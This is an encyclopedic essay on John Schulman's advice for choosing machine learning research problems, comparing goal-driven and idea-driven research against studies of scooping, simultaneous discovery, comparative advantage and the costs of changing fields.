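# John Schulman's advice on choosing research problems, and its use in AI alignment

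## What Schulman's guide says about choosing problems

John Schulman's *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* is an essay advising new researchers in machine learning (ML), the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data or experience instead of following hand-written rules. Schulman wrote it in December 2017 and posted it on his website on 24 January 2020. His main advice is to pick a specific result to achieve and solve whatever problems stand in the way, instead of looking for improvements to the latest papers. Researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, have since used the essay too.

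Schulman works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. He took a physics degree at Caltech in 2010 and then a doctorate at UC Berkeley under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing his doctorate. Manke reported for UC Berkeley that Schulman led the OpenAI reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

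His best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), limits how far a program's behaviour can shift in one step of training. OpenAI later used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's judgments of a model's answers. This is Schulman's main contribution to alignment because it lets developers train a model towards what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. Buteau, in *Lessons from John Schulman*, also lists a study of giving feedback on each step of a mathematical solution rather than only on the final answer, and a proposal to use one model's critiques to help people judge another model's output.

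In August 2024 Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He stayed about six months, then announced in February 2025 that he was moving to Thinking Machines Lab. That September, the podcaster Patel (2026) introduced him as the company's chief scientist in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*.

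Most of this came after the guide. When Schulman wrote it, he had spent five years in graduate school and two at OpenAI, and he was testing his algorithms on video games. He had also worked on robots and simulated bodies. Language models were not yet the field's main subject, and ChatGPT came out five years later.

### Origin and structure

Schulman wrote the guide for the OpenAI Fellows programme, which trained people new to AI research. He bases the advice on his own research and his experience advising others.

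He also recommends two older essays. In *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming argued that scientists who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. In *Principles of Effective Research*, the physicist Michael Nielsen distinguished people who solve problems their field already recognises from people who find new problems worth solving. Schulman expects his guide to cover similar ground but to be "more tuned to the peculiar features of ML".

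Schulman's guide has three parts, which match what he calls the keys to success: working on the right problems, making continual progress on them, and growing as a researcher. For making progress, he recommends keeping a notebook with an entry for every day and reviewing it every week or two. He also warns that researchers more often drop promising ideas too early than stick with bad ones too long. The part on personal growth is mostly about reading. He advises newcomers to read textbooks and doctoral theses as well as papers, and to rebuild published methods so that they can compare their results with the originals.

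The first and longest part of Schulman's guide is about choosing problems, and the subject comes up again in the other two parts. For instance, a researcher who looks back over several months of their notebook may notice a series of half-finished projects.

### Why the choice of problem comes first

Schulman considers the ability to choose the right problems more important than "raw technical skill". He has noticed that exceptionally smart, hard-working people sometimes fail to do great research, and he thinks the main reason is that they work on unimportant problems. He often sees researchers take on projects that seem sensible but could only slightly improve some metric. He advises them to ask before starting how large the potential upside is, and whether success would mean "a 10% improvement or a 10X improvement".

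Schulman says small gains are worth having when they add up. His example is the 2012 image-recognition system built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, which had no radically new component but combined many small improvements to reach a result that surprised almost everyone at the time. A method that brings only a small gain on its own has to be very simple, or nobody will use it, including the person who found it. Schulman illustrates this with rough numbers, saying that a method that brings a 10 percent improvement had better take two lines of code, while one that brings 50 percent can take ten.

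At the start of the guide, Schulman asks readers to list the findings and achievements in ML that they have found most interesting and to work out what makes each one stand out. Later he asks them to return to the list and consider whether their own long-term plan could reach that standard. If they cannot see a path to something they would be proud of, he advises them to change the plan.

Schulman's ranking is hard to test. People often learn which problems were important only after somebody has solved them, so a talented researcher's failure can look like a poor choice of problem when the cause was bad luck or a missing skill. Schulman names no examples of such failures and does not count them. But part of his case does not depend on a survey, because if a project can yield at most a 10 percent improvement, more skill will not make it yield ten times as much.

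### Taste and how to develop it

Schulman calls the ability to choose good problems "taste", and he thinks people mostly learn it. They learn by watching which ideas later work builds on, and which ones the field ignores because they are too complicated, too fragile, or too small an improvement on earlier work.

Schulman gives four ways to speed this up:

1. Read a lot of papers critically, and if possible discuss them with people who know the subject better.
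2. Join a research group whose members work on similar topics, so as to absorb their experience as well as one's own.
3. Ask experienced researchers what to work on. Schulman sees no shame in taking an idea from someone else, because "ideas are cheap" and the skill lies in deciding which one to pursue and in carrying it out well.
4. Spend time alone thinking about what makes research useful: when theory helps, when an experimental result carries over to other settings, why some ideas spread while others vanish, and which lines of work will make the rest obsolete.

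Schulman's evidence for the first three is that bursts of influential work tend to come from a small number of groups and institutions. He thinks these groups stay slightly ahead of everyone else because they have a higher density of expertise and perspective, not because their members are dramatically smarter. That may be right, but strong groups also attract strong applicants and tend to have more money and computing power. Although the clustering is a good reason to join such a group, it is weaker evidence that shared taste makes the group productive.

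Schulman has since returned to the subject in interviews. In May 2024 Patel asked him, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, what might still limit AI models once they could work coherently for long periods. Schulman suggested that one limit might be that human experts have taste and deal better with ambiguity, which he could imagine mattering for research. According to Buteau, he also described reinforcement learning research in that interview as a mixture of experiment and reasoning from first principles about what to test. In another interview, after he joined Thinking Machines, he discussed how the field's talent had shifted towards engineering and away from research taste, according to the summary in daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*.

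Two of Schulman's remarks in TeamDay's *John Schulman* bear directly on the guide. He thinks a lab notebook is probably even more useful now, because a researcher can paste it into a language model and ask for feedback. He also thinks Universe, an early OpenAI project that tried to train one general agent on many environments at once, was the right idea perhaps a decade too early. Asking about potential upside, as the guide suggests, would not have revealed this problem, because Universe had plenty of upside. It failed because the systems of the day could not generalise well enough.

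On Patel's panel in September 2026, Schulman said research still gets stuck where models have worse judgment, so a model that writes far more code than a person does not make anyone a hundred times more productive. He was explaining why AI progress had not become explosive, not giving career advice, but he ranked judgment above technical output much as he had in his 2017 advice to newcomers.

### Idea-driven and goal-driven research

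Schulman describes two ways of choosing a research problem. In idea-driven research, a person follows "some sector of the literature", reads a paper showing how to do X, and has an idea of how to do X even better. They then work on a project to test that idea. In goal-driven research, a person starts from "a vision of some new AI capabilities you'd like to achieve" and solves the problems that bring that goal closer.

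Both kinds of researcher read papers, but the idea-driven researcher gets the question from a paper, while the goal-driven researcher starts with the goal of making something that does not exist yet. The goal-driven researcher tries a variety of existing methods from the literature and then develops new ones that improve on them.

Schulman concedes that idea-driven and goal-driven research overlap, because every subfield of ML has its own goals. He mentions object detection, in which a program finds and labels the things in a picture. Someone who reads about the best existing detector and thinks of a way to improve it is doing idea-driven work, but the improvement also advances the subfield's goal. In that sense, all idea-driven research is goal-driven.

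Schulman defines a goal narrowly. It must be more specific than the goal of the whole subfield, and it should be closer to "make X work for the first time" than to "make X work better". One of his own goals as a doctoral student, getting a simulated humanoid robot to learn to run from scratch, meets both conditions, while "better object detection" meets neither.

A project can meet one condition without the other. A researcher who wants to halve a detector's errors on night-time footage has a specific goal, but that goal is to make something work better. Even the 2012 image-recognition system, which Schulman cites as an example of small steps toward a larger aim, is hard to classify, because programs could already classify images and this one did so much more accurately. His wording allows for such cases, since he introduces the distinction with "roughly speaking" and the second condition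 is a matter of degree. It works better as a question to ask about a project than as a way of sorting projects into two groups.

Schulman recommends goal-driven research "for most people" and has mostly worked that way himself. His first reason is that researchers all over the world read the same papers, arrive at similar ideas and risk being beaten to publication.

Later summaries change the advice in small ways. In *How to create loops for AI Research*, pakodas says Schulman tells researchers to choose an outcome and reason backwards to the experiments. This is a fair summary, though Schulman does not talk about reasoning backwards. But pakodas puts it under a heading about picking problems that generalise, whereas Schulman wants the *solutions* to be general, so that a method invented for one goal can be applied to other problems. He is content for the goal itself to be as specific as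 a running robot.

### The "unique background" version

Another short version of the advice, that researchers should work where their unique background gives them an edge, departs further from the guide. Schulman never wrote this, and neither "unique background" nor "edge" appears in the guide. He uses "background" for the introductory sections of papers and theses, and once for material that a researcher can "pick up" during a project. In that last case, researchers acquire the background because of the problem they chose, which is almost the reverse of choosing a problem to suit their background.

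The short version appears to run together three separate passages. In one, Schulman tells readers who are not in a strong research group not to despair. He says they will have to work harder to get ahead, and that it is "extra-important to specialize and develop your own unique perspective". This is the closest he comes to the popular phrase, but he is advising them to develop a perspective they don't yet have, to make up for a disadvantage.

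The second passage is part of his argument for goal-driven research. He writes that having one's own goal provides "a perspective that's differentiated from the rest of the community", which leads to questions that nobody else is asking. This perspective results from choosing the problem. Two people with identical training could come to see the field differently because only one of them wanted to make a robot run. Schulman also says that idea-driven researchers need a divergent perspective and an exceptionally deep understanding of the subject if they hope to make breakthroughs, but he gives this as a reason that route is difficult.

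The third passage is the only one in which he mentions an advantage he already had. He writes that he settled on policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a program's behaviour directly in small steps, partly because "I could leverage my strength in optimization". His first reason was that these methods seemed the easiest to understand and analyse mathematically. Both reasons concern his choice of method. He had already chosen the problem, robotic locomotion, because the goal was concrete and the end result excited him.

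## Goal-driven research and the case for it

Schulman's main argument against idea-driven research is that someone who has read the same papers may publish first. Researchers with a specific goal of their own run into different obstacles and so ask different questions. He argues that these questions let them make "larger leaps of progress".

Schulman also says that a goal keeps people motivated through a long project, because they can wake up each morning and imagine achieving it. He adds that a goal lets members of a team work on different parts of the same problem, whereas he thinks idea-driven work goes best with only one or two people.

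Sociologists and economists have studied how often researchers reach the same result and what the slower ones lose. Schulman's evidence that an unusual goal leads to larger advances comes mostly from his own career.

### The knot-tying robot and the running robot

For the first half of his doctorate, Schulman wanted robots to handle objects that change shape, so that a surgical robot could tie knots or a household robot could fold clothes. His adviser, Abbeel, had made this the lab's main goal, but Schulman came up with his own approach. He would have the robot learn from human demonstrations, starting with the PR2, a two-armed research robot, tying knots in rope.

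Schulman ran into several problems he had not expected. One was trajectory optimization, calculating a path for the robot that, for example, avoids collisions without wasting movement. He says his work on this subproblem became the most influential product of the project.

In the second half of his doctorate he turned to reinforcement learning and set out to make a simulated 3D robot learn to run from scratch. Working with policy gradient methods, he developed two new techniques:

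- **Trust region policy optimization (TRPO)** looks for the most useful change to the program's behaviour that still keeps it close to the old behaviour, so that one bad step does not ruin what the program has learned.
- **Generalized advantage estimation (GAE)** estimates how much better an action was than the program's usual behaviour, blending short-term and long-term evidence to keep the estimate from being too noisy or too skewed.

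With these he eventually got the simulated humanoid to run.

While Schulman was getting his first results, the AI company DeepMind presented its deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games. It used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total future reward from each available action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Many researchers then tried to improve Q-learning for Atari. Schulman had already explored Q-learning and decided that it did not suit locomotion, so he kept working on policy gradients. He does not give his reason in the guide, but one difficulty is that an Atari joystick offers at most 18 actions, while a robot can apply any amount of force at each joint, within limits. He later developed PPO, which keeps much of TRPO's stability with a simpler calculation.

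Schulman's story supports his point that an unusual problem can lead a researcher to different ideas. Someone trying to raise Atari scores would have had good reason to switch to Q-learning at that point. But the story doesn't show that goal-driven research is better than idea-driven research. DeepMind's own project fits his definition of goal-driven work, since it made a new capability work for the first time, and only the researchers who followed were idea-driven. PPO looks a lot like an idea-driven project, because Schulman took his own published method and found a better way to do the same thing.

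### Keeping the solution general

A researcher can reach a goal with a method that is no use to anyone else. For example, an engineer might get a simulated robot to run by programming each leg's movement by hand, but this would not advance machine learning. Schulman calls this taking the goal "too literally", and he tells researchers to consider only solutions that seem general enough to work on other problems.

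When Schulman worked on locomotion, he avoided building knowledge about that task into the solution. He did choose some of the program's inputs by hand and add rewards for partial progress, to see early signs that learning was possible. But he kept these changes simple and did not let them affect the algorithm he was developing. Later, when he was testing on video games, he made sure that his ideas could work equally well on robots.

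This rule explains much of the lasting value of both projects. Few people need a simulated humanoid that runs, but PPO turned out to be useful for training language models, which Schulman was not working on when he designed it. Without the rule, a goal-driven researcher could end up with an impressive demonstration but no method others can use.

Schulman also wants small improvements to serve a larger goal, as they did in the 2012 image-recognition system. A goal-driven researcher may therefore spend most days on the same kind of incremental work as an idea-driven one, but the goal determines which improvements are worth making.

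### How often researchers reach the same result

The sociologist Robert Merton called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them, and that people had been independently rediscovering this fact itself for centuries. His explanation, which resembles Schulman's, was that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem, even if they never meet.

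In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". If so, goal-driven researchers also make discoveries that someone else would have made eventually. But they can still hope that nobody else is about to make the same discoveries.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's theory on 12,564 highly cited papers published between 1900 and 2020. They chose papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older work it built on. They counted papers as multiples if the papers had displaced the same predecessor. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s.

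Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs do tend to come in multiples, but less evenly than Merton's model implied. Merton had used a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate and makes large clusters very rare. Li and colleagues found more large clusters than that distribution predicts, both in their own data and in three other collections, including Merton's 264 historical cases. So the risk that another researcher will make the same discovery may depend heavily on the problem. Their measure is indirect, though, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without containing the same idea. Their data also left out conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work.

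A study of machine learning itself found far fewer collisions. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) examined 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year, by different authors, that had a similar influence on later work. An initial search found 483,809 pairs, but only 162 remained after he filtered out papers with few citations or no clear topic, and only four of those pairs were on the same topic.

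Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics. For the comparison, he used *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), in which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn checked 80 highly cited candidates by hand and classed 34 as independent simultaneous discoveries.

Huang's method would miss many scooped researchers, so this may be weaker evidence against Schulman than it seems. He suggests that AI researchers post their work online so quickly that, when several groups are working towards the same discovery, one publishes first and the others cite it. Researchers in those other groups may well have been scooped. Other scooped researchers may never publish. Huang found that 71 percent of the papers ICLR rejected never appeared anywhere else, and he cannot tell from his data how many of them had been scooped.

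### What being scooped costs

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much researchers lose by being scooped in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, but the structure stays hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever one team uploaded a structure before a rival had released the same or a very similar one. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

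In one of these races, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but uploaded its structure a week after the Irvine team did. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

On average, scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners, and scooped projects were only 2.6 percent less likely to be published. Since both teams had finished the work independently, most of this difference probably reflects the reward for being first. Better labs might also win more often, but Hill and Stein found it hard to predict which team would win and adjusted for the teams' characteristics.

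Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen in a similar situation. The biologists were much too pessimistic:

| | Biologists' estimate | Archive data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

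The losses were larger for people early in their careers, the readers Schulman was addressing. After being scooped, novices received 34 percent fewer citations to their later work, while experienced scientists received 16 percent fewer. Little-known labs also gained less from winning a race. They received 46 percent of the two papers' citations when they beat a prestigious lab, while prestigious labs received 65 percent when they beat a little-known one. A newcomer therefore has more reason than an established researcher to avoid a race.

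Competition can also make research worse. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, but that these structures were of significantly lower quality.

These numbers may not apply to machine learning. A protein structure has one right answer, so the second paper adds little, whereas two ways of training a robot may both be useful. Hill and Stein think the penalty could be smaller in fields with more open-ended questions. On the other hand, they mostly studied teams that had already finished. When a rival published before a team had finished, the team could still change its project, but it took 1.4 years longer to upload its structure than teams scooped after uploading.

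Being scooped also harms the researcher without necessarily harming science. Merton argued that having several teams work on a hard, important problem raises the chance that anyone solves it. Independent discoveries also help confirm a result and make other scientists less likely to overlook it. If everyone avoided crowded problems, some important ones might get too little work. Schulman was advising individuals and did not consider this.

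### Crowding since 2017

Researchers have much more to read, and more rivals, than when Schulman wrote the guide. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris described as a stopgap. Submissions still rose that month, to a record 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years to September (Avasthi, 2026).

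These counts cover papers in many fields and don't measure how often ideas are duplicated. Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. If so, they probably also make it easier to read a paper and quickly test the obvious next step, which would strengthen Schulman's warning about idea-driven research.

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) used a language model to search more than 26,000 papers from eight fields, including machine learning, for passages that closely resembled recent work by other people. They compared each paper with a sample of fixed size, so the growth of the literature could not by itself produce more matches. The average share of a paper's text that matched earlier work rose from 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025. They also found 139 pairs of passages in 2025 that made essentially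 the same scientific point, more than five times the earlier yearly average.

Doron-Arad and Mossel did not measure whether whole papers had the same main contribution, and they note that AI writing tools may be spreading standard phrases. Their results are some evidence that researchers increasingly repeat one another, but do not show that more people are getting scooped.

### When a goal does not protect against being scooped

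The races Hill and Stein studied fit awkwardly with Schulman's argument because the losing teams were already goal-driven by his definition. They wanted a specific result, the structure of a particular protein, and were often trying to determine it for the first time. They were scooped because another team had the same goal.

Machine learning has crowded goals too. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) cites GoogLeNet and VGG as an example of overlapping work. Separate teams developed these two networks in parallel, and both teams had entered the same 2014 image-recognition competition. A newcomer who picks an exciting AI capability as a goal may find several large companies already working on it.

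A goal must be unusual as well as specific to protect a researcher from being scooped. Schulman implies this when he says he chose a different problem from the rest of the community. But his knot-tying project is a poor example of this, because Abbeel had chosen the goal for the whole lab and Schulman's own contribution was the approach. The project suggests that a researcher can share a goal with other people and still do original work by pursuing it differently. An unusual goal is also risky, since other people may be avoiding it because it is useless or not yet possible.

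Following a literature closely also seems compatible with making a breakthrough. Li and colleagues found that 62 percent of highly disruptive papers were in the same field as the older paper they cited most, compared with 1.5 percent expected by chance. They concluded that breakthroughs usually come from focused work within an existing line of research. The finding doesn't show how the researchers chose their problems, though, and some of them surely had goals of their own.

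Schulman's success is weak evidence that his strategy works for most people, because researchers who spent years on an unusual goal and failed are less likely to write popular guides. Endorsements from two other people are also weak evidence, because neither person compared the results of the two approaches. In *Personal Research Goals* (2020), a doctoral student thanks Schulman for putting into words a distinction that had taken a year and a half to work out. *chase capability* says its writer became more convinced of the advice after a month observing goal-driven research as an intern at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation.

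Schulman cites no study that makes this comparison, and the studies of scooping and simultaneous discovery described above did not group researchers by how they chose their problems. A fair test would have to record why researchers chose each project when they started it, because it is easy to describe a successful series of small ideas afterwards as the pursuit of a single goal.

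## What gives a researcher an edge

An edge is whatever makes a researcher more likely than others to succeed on a problem. The word can mean at least four different things, and they do not always favour the same project:

| Meaning of "edge" | Question for the researcher | Support in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Being better at a task | Can I do this better than other people can? | Some: Schulman chose a method partly because he was strong in optimization |
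| Comparative advantage | Which task costs me least in other work? | None |
| Working where few others do | Would anyone else solve this? | Some: he warns that people who read the same papers get scooped |
| Seeing a problem differently | Do I ask questions that others don't? | Strong: this is his main argument for having a goal of one's own |

In the guide, Schulman comes closest to discussing comparative advantage when he says that a shared goal lets team members work on different parts of a problem, but he doesn't say who should take which part. He also warns against relying too heavily on existing strengths, because it is easy to settle into "a comfort zone of methods you understand well".

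### Comparative advantage

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why two countries can gain from trade even when one of them makes everything more efficiently. The same reasoning applies to two alignment researchers, A and B. Each can spend a year on interpretability (working out what happens inside an AI model) or on evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). They would produce these amounts of useful work:

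| | Interpretability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 3 |

Researcher A is better than researcher B at both interpretability and evaluations, and A's best subject is interpretability. But together they produce 17 units if A works on evaluations and B on interpretability, compared with 13 if they swap.

A gives up 10 units of interpretability to produce 9 of evaluations, or about 1.1 per unit of evaluations. B gives up 8 to produce 3, or about 2.7 per unit. A gives up less, so A has the comparative advantage in evaluations, even though A is better at interpretability.

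This assumes that somebody has to do each job and that a unit of either is worth the same. If only the total mattered, both should work on interpretability and produce 18 units. It also assumes their skills stay fixed. If B learned to produce more than 7 units of evaluations, A should go back to interpretability. New researchers can improve that much, so a comparative advantage worked out early in a career may not last.

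The idea is hard for one person to apply, because A has to know what B could do. Taking the advice also reduces A's own output from 10 to 9, while the gain is in B's work.

### Crowded and neglected problems

A researcher who works on a problem that someone else would have solved anyway adds less than the solution is worth. A simple formula captures this:

*expected addition = value of a solution × your chance of success × chance that nobody else succeeds*

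Here are three invented problems:

| Problem | Value | Your chance | Chance nobody else succeeds | Expected addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded and important | 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Quieter, and fits your skills | 40 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Neglected but minor | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Solving the crowded problem is worth two and a half times as much as solving the quieter one, but working on it adds less than a fifth as much. Only six or seven rivals, each with the same 30 percent chance, are needed to bring the chance that they all fail down to about 10 percent. Working on the minor problem adds the least, even though nobody else is working on it, so a lack of rivals is not enough to make a problem worth choosing.

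The formula treats the researcher's success and the rivals' failure as independent. In practice, people who use the same methods tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the crowded problem even less attractive. Someone with a very different approach might succeed where the rivals fail, but even if that happened every time they failed, the crowded problem would add only 100 × 0.1 = 10. The quieter problem would add at least 40 × 0.3 = 12, because if the researcher has a 50 percent chance of success and there is an 80 percent chance that nobody else succeeds, both must happen at least 30 percent of the time.

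The other assumption matters more. It is that a researcher adds no value by solving a problem sooner than others would, or by finding a second solution that is useful in its own right. In this example, the crowded problem becomes the better choice if a researcher who solves it still adds more than about 57 percent of its value when others solve it too. The fraction could easily be that high for an urgent problem.

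The formula also measures what the field gains, which differs from what the researcher gains. Structural biologists who were scooped still got most of the citations they would have received for publishing first, so someone who mainly wants a successful career has less reason to avoid problems that many others are working on.

AI may be making popular subjects more crowded. According to FQxI's *Risky Business*, James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues studied 41 million papers and found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Scientists who used AI to write papers also published over three times as many as those who didn't.

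### The cost of leaving one's field

If researchers' existing knowledge gives them an edge, they should do worse when they move away from it. Hill, Yin and colleagues tested this on millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). For papers, they measured how far an author had moved by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those the author had cited before. Of the papers closest to their author's earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of those furthest from it.

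The penalty could come from lost expertise, but researchers who change fields also leave behind a reputation and a network of colleagues. The evaluator in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviewed an earlier version of the study. The evaluator praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

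Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, looked for the penalty among beginners, who might escape it because they have less expertise and reputation to lose. They studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers used the text of published abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were.

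After adjusting for grades, test scores and other characteristics, Xiang and colleagues found that an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15 percent. A 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average, on a 4-point scale, had about the same effect. Among students who enrolled, those who had made such a change were 10.7 percent less likely to graduate at any given time.

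The admission penalty is small, and it reflects what committees thought of the applicants rather than how good their research was. Students who had changed subject published about as much as the others and were cited about as often. But they were no more likely to be in the top 20 percent of their cohort, so there is no sign that a few outstanding students made up for the slower progress of the rest.

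Continuing the same line of work can also hurt a researcher when a field changes quickly. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, then displaced many of the methods these researchers knew. For each year up to 2022, the study scored from 0 to 100 how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their old ones.

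After 2012, each additional 10 points of similarity was associated with 0.28 more papers a year and a citation ranking 1.8 percentile points lower. This drop in ranking was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Bao and colleagues estimate that the declining popularity of old topics explains only about a fifth of it. They do not claim to have proved cause and effect. When they compared matched pairs of researchers, the difference in citations was too small to rule out chance.

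The study is a warning about relying on old methods more than about keeping an old goal. Researchers who applied deep learning to their old problem counted as having moved away from their earlier work. A goal-driven researcher could do the same, since Schulman recommends trying different methods on the same goal.

### When outsiders succeed

Outsiders sometimes solve problems that experts could not. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years. Outside solvers solved 49 of the 166 problems in the study, which came from 26 companies and had an average prize of about $30,000.

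Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable replies, including 39 from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. The evidence is fairly weak because the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level and relied on respondents' own ratings.

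Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests did somewhat better, so the winners were not people who knew a little about everything. Of the winners, 72.5 percent based their solution at least partly on an existing one, either their own or someone else's. One physicist solved a chemical engineering problem by applying principles of electromagnetism that would have been familiar to other physicists.

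Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They measured how far each paper was published from its authors' usual journals and conferences. In a sample of about ten million biomedical papers, those published in the most surprising places by this measure were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited 10 percent of their year. This distance predicted success better than a varied career or a team from several fields. The link was even stronger in physics, but it was not significant for patents.

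This finding doesn't contradict the pivot penalty. Both studies counted citations to published papers, but they measured different kinds of movement. Hill, Yin and colleagues looked at whether researchers drew on unfamiliar literature, while Shi and Evans looked at whether they published for an unfamiliar audience. A physicist who uses familiar methods and cites mostly physics, but publishes the result in a biology journal, has made a small pivot and a long expedition. If the physicist instead gives up physics and learns biology from the beginning, the pivot is large, and they may have little to offer that biologists don't already know.

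The studies of outsiders also leave out many failures. Shi and Evans could count only papers that had passed peer review, and work far from a researcher's earlier work is less likely to be published. If reviewers are harder on outsiders, the papers that get through will be unusually good. Shi and Evans do not claim that expeditions make papers more successful.

A contest also benefits its organiser more than it benefits most entrants. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions to InnoCentive, only 59 won anything. The organiser needs just one outsider with the right idea, but a researcher choosing a career has to consider the chance of being one of the many who don't succeed.

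Being an outsider may still help people come up with ideas. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which carpenters, roofers and inline skaters tried to improve safety equipment for their own activity and for the other two. Each group proposed more novel designs for the activities it didn't know. But a novel design may not work. Jeppesen and Lakhani similarly say that a useful perspective on a scientific problem has to be relevant as well as different.

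### Joining a strong group

Schulman observes that much of the important work comes from a few groups, and he attributes this to their concentration of expertise. This seems to be a reason not to try to be different. Joining such a group could make a researcher more capable but also easier to replace, because its members hear the same talks, share methods and discuss the same papers.

Under the crowding formula, these effects can cancel out. Suppose joining a group raises a researcher's chance of solving the quieter problem from 0.5 to 0.8, but several colleagues are also working on it, so the chance that nobody else succeeds falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The expected addition is still 40 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16. If the researcher could learn from the group while working on a part of the problem that colleagues neglected, the addition would rise to 40 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 25.6.

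Schulman calls a unique perspective "extra-important" for researchers outside strong groups, which suggests he thinks it matters inside them too. His knot-tying project drew on both advantages, since he took his own approach to a goal he shared with his lab.

The history of deep learning offers some support for this combination. Bao and colleagues found that researchers' papers had more impact when they worked with highly cited coauthors, but less when they had often worked with the same people before. After 2013, successful teams brought in more new collaborators. Researchers choose their coauthors, so this doesn't prove that the collaborations caused the success, but it fits the idea that a strong group benefits from newcomers who don't yet think like the rest.

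### Knowing one's own edge

Researchers need to know their edge to use it, and beginners often don't, because they have tried too few kinds of work to compare themselves with others. Schulman's own example suggests that an edge can come from doing research. He worked on trajectory optimization for the knot-tying project, whose goal came from his adviser, before he used his strength in optimization on the running robot.

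One way for researchers to find their edge is to try different things. Schulman suggests spending a fixed amount of time, such as one day a week, on something completely different from the main project, though he admits he hasn't tried this himself. He also warns that a new idea usually takes sustained effort to give good results, so a few disappointing days are poor evidence that someone has no talent for a subject.

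People who do have expertise may overrate its relevance. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 for a practical way to determine longitude at sea. Jeppesen and Lakhani recount that Isaac Newton, who was advising the prize board, insisted that only an astronomical method could work. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, eventually solved the problem with a better clock. Harrison also used the tools of his own trade, and his confidence in them turned out to be justified. Before he succeeded, it would have been hard to tell which of the two was overrating his field.

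This kind of mistake can reverse the result of the crowding example. The quieter problem adds 16 if the researcher's background really gives them a 50 percent chance of success. If the true chance is 6 percent, about the share of InnoCentive submitters who ever won, it adds 1.9, less than the crowded problem. The quieter problem is still the better choice if the true chance is above about 9 percent, so a researcher can be overconfident and still choose well.

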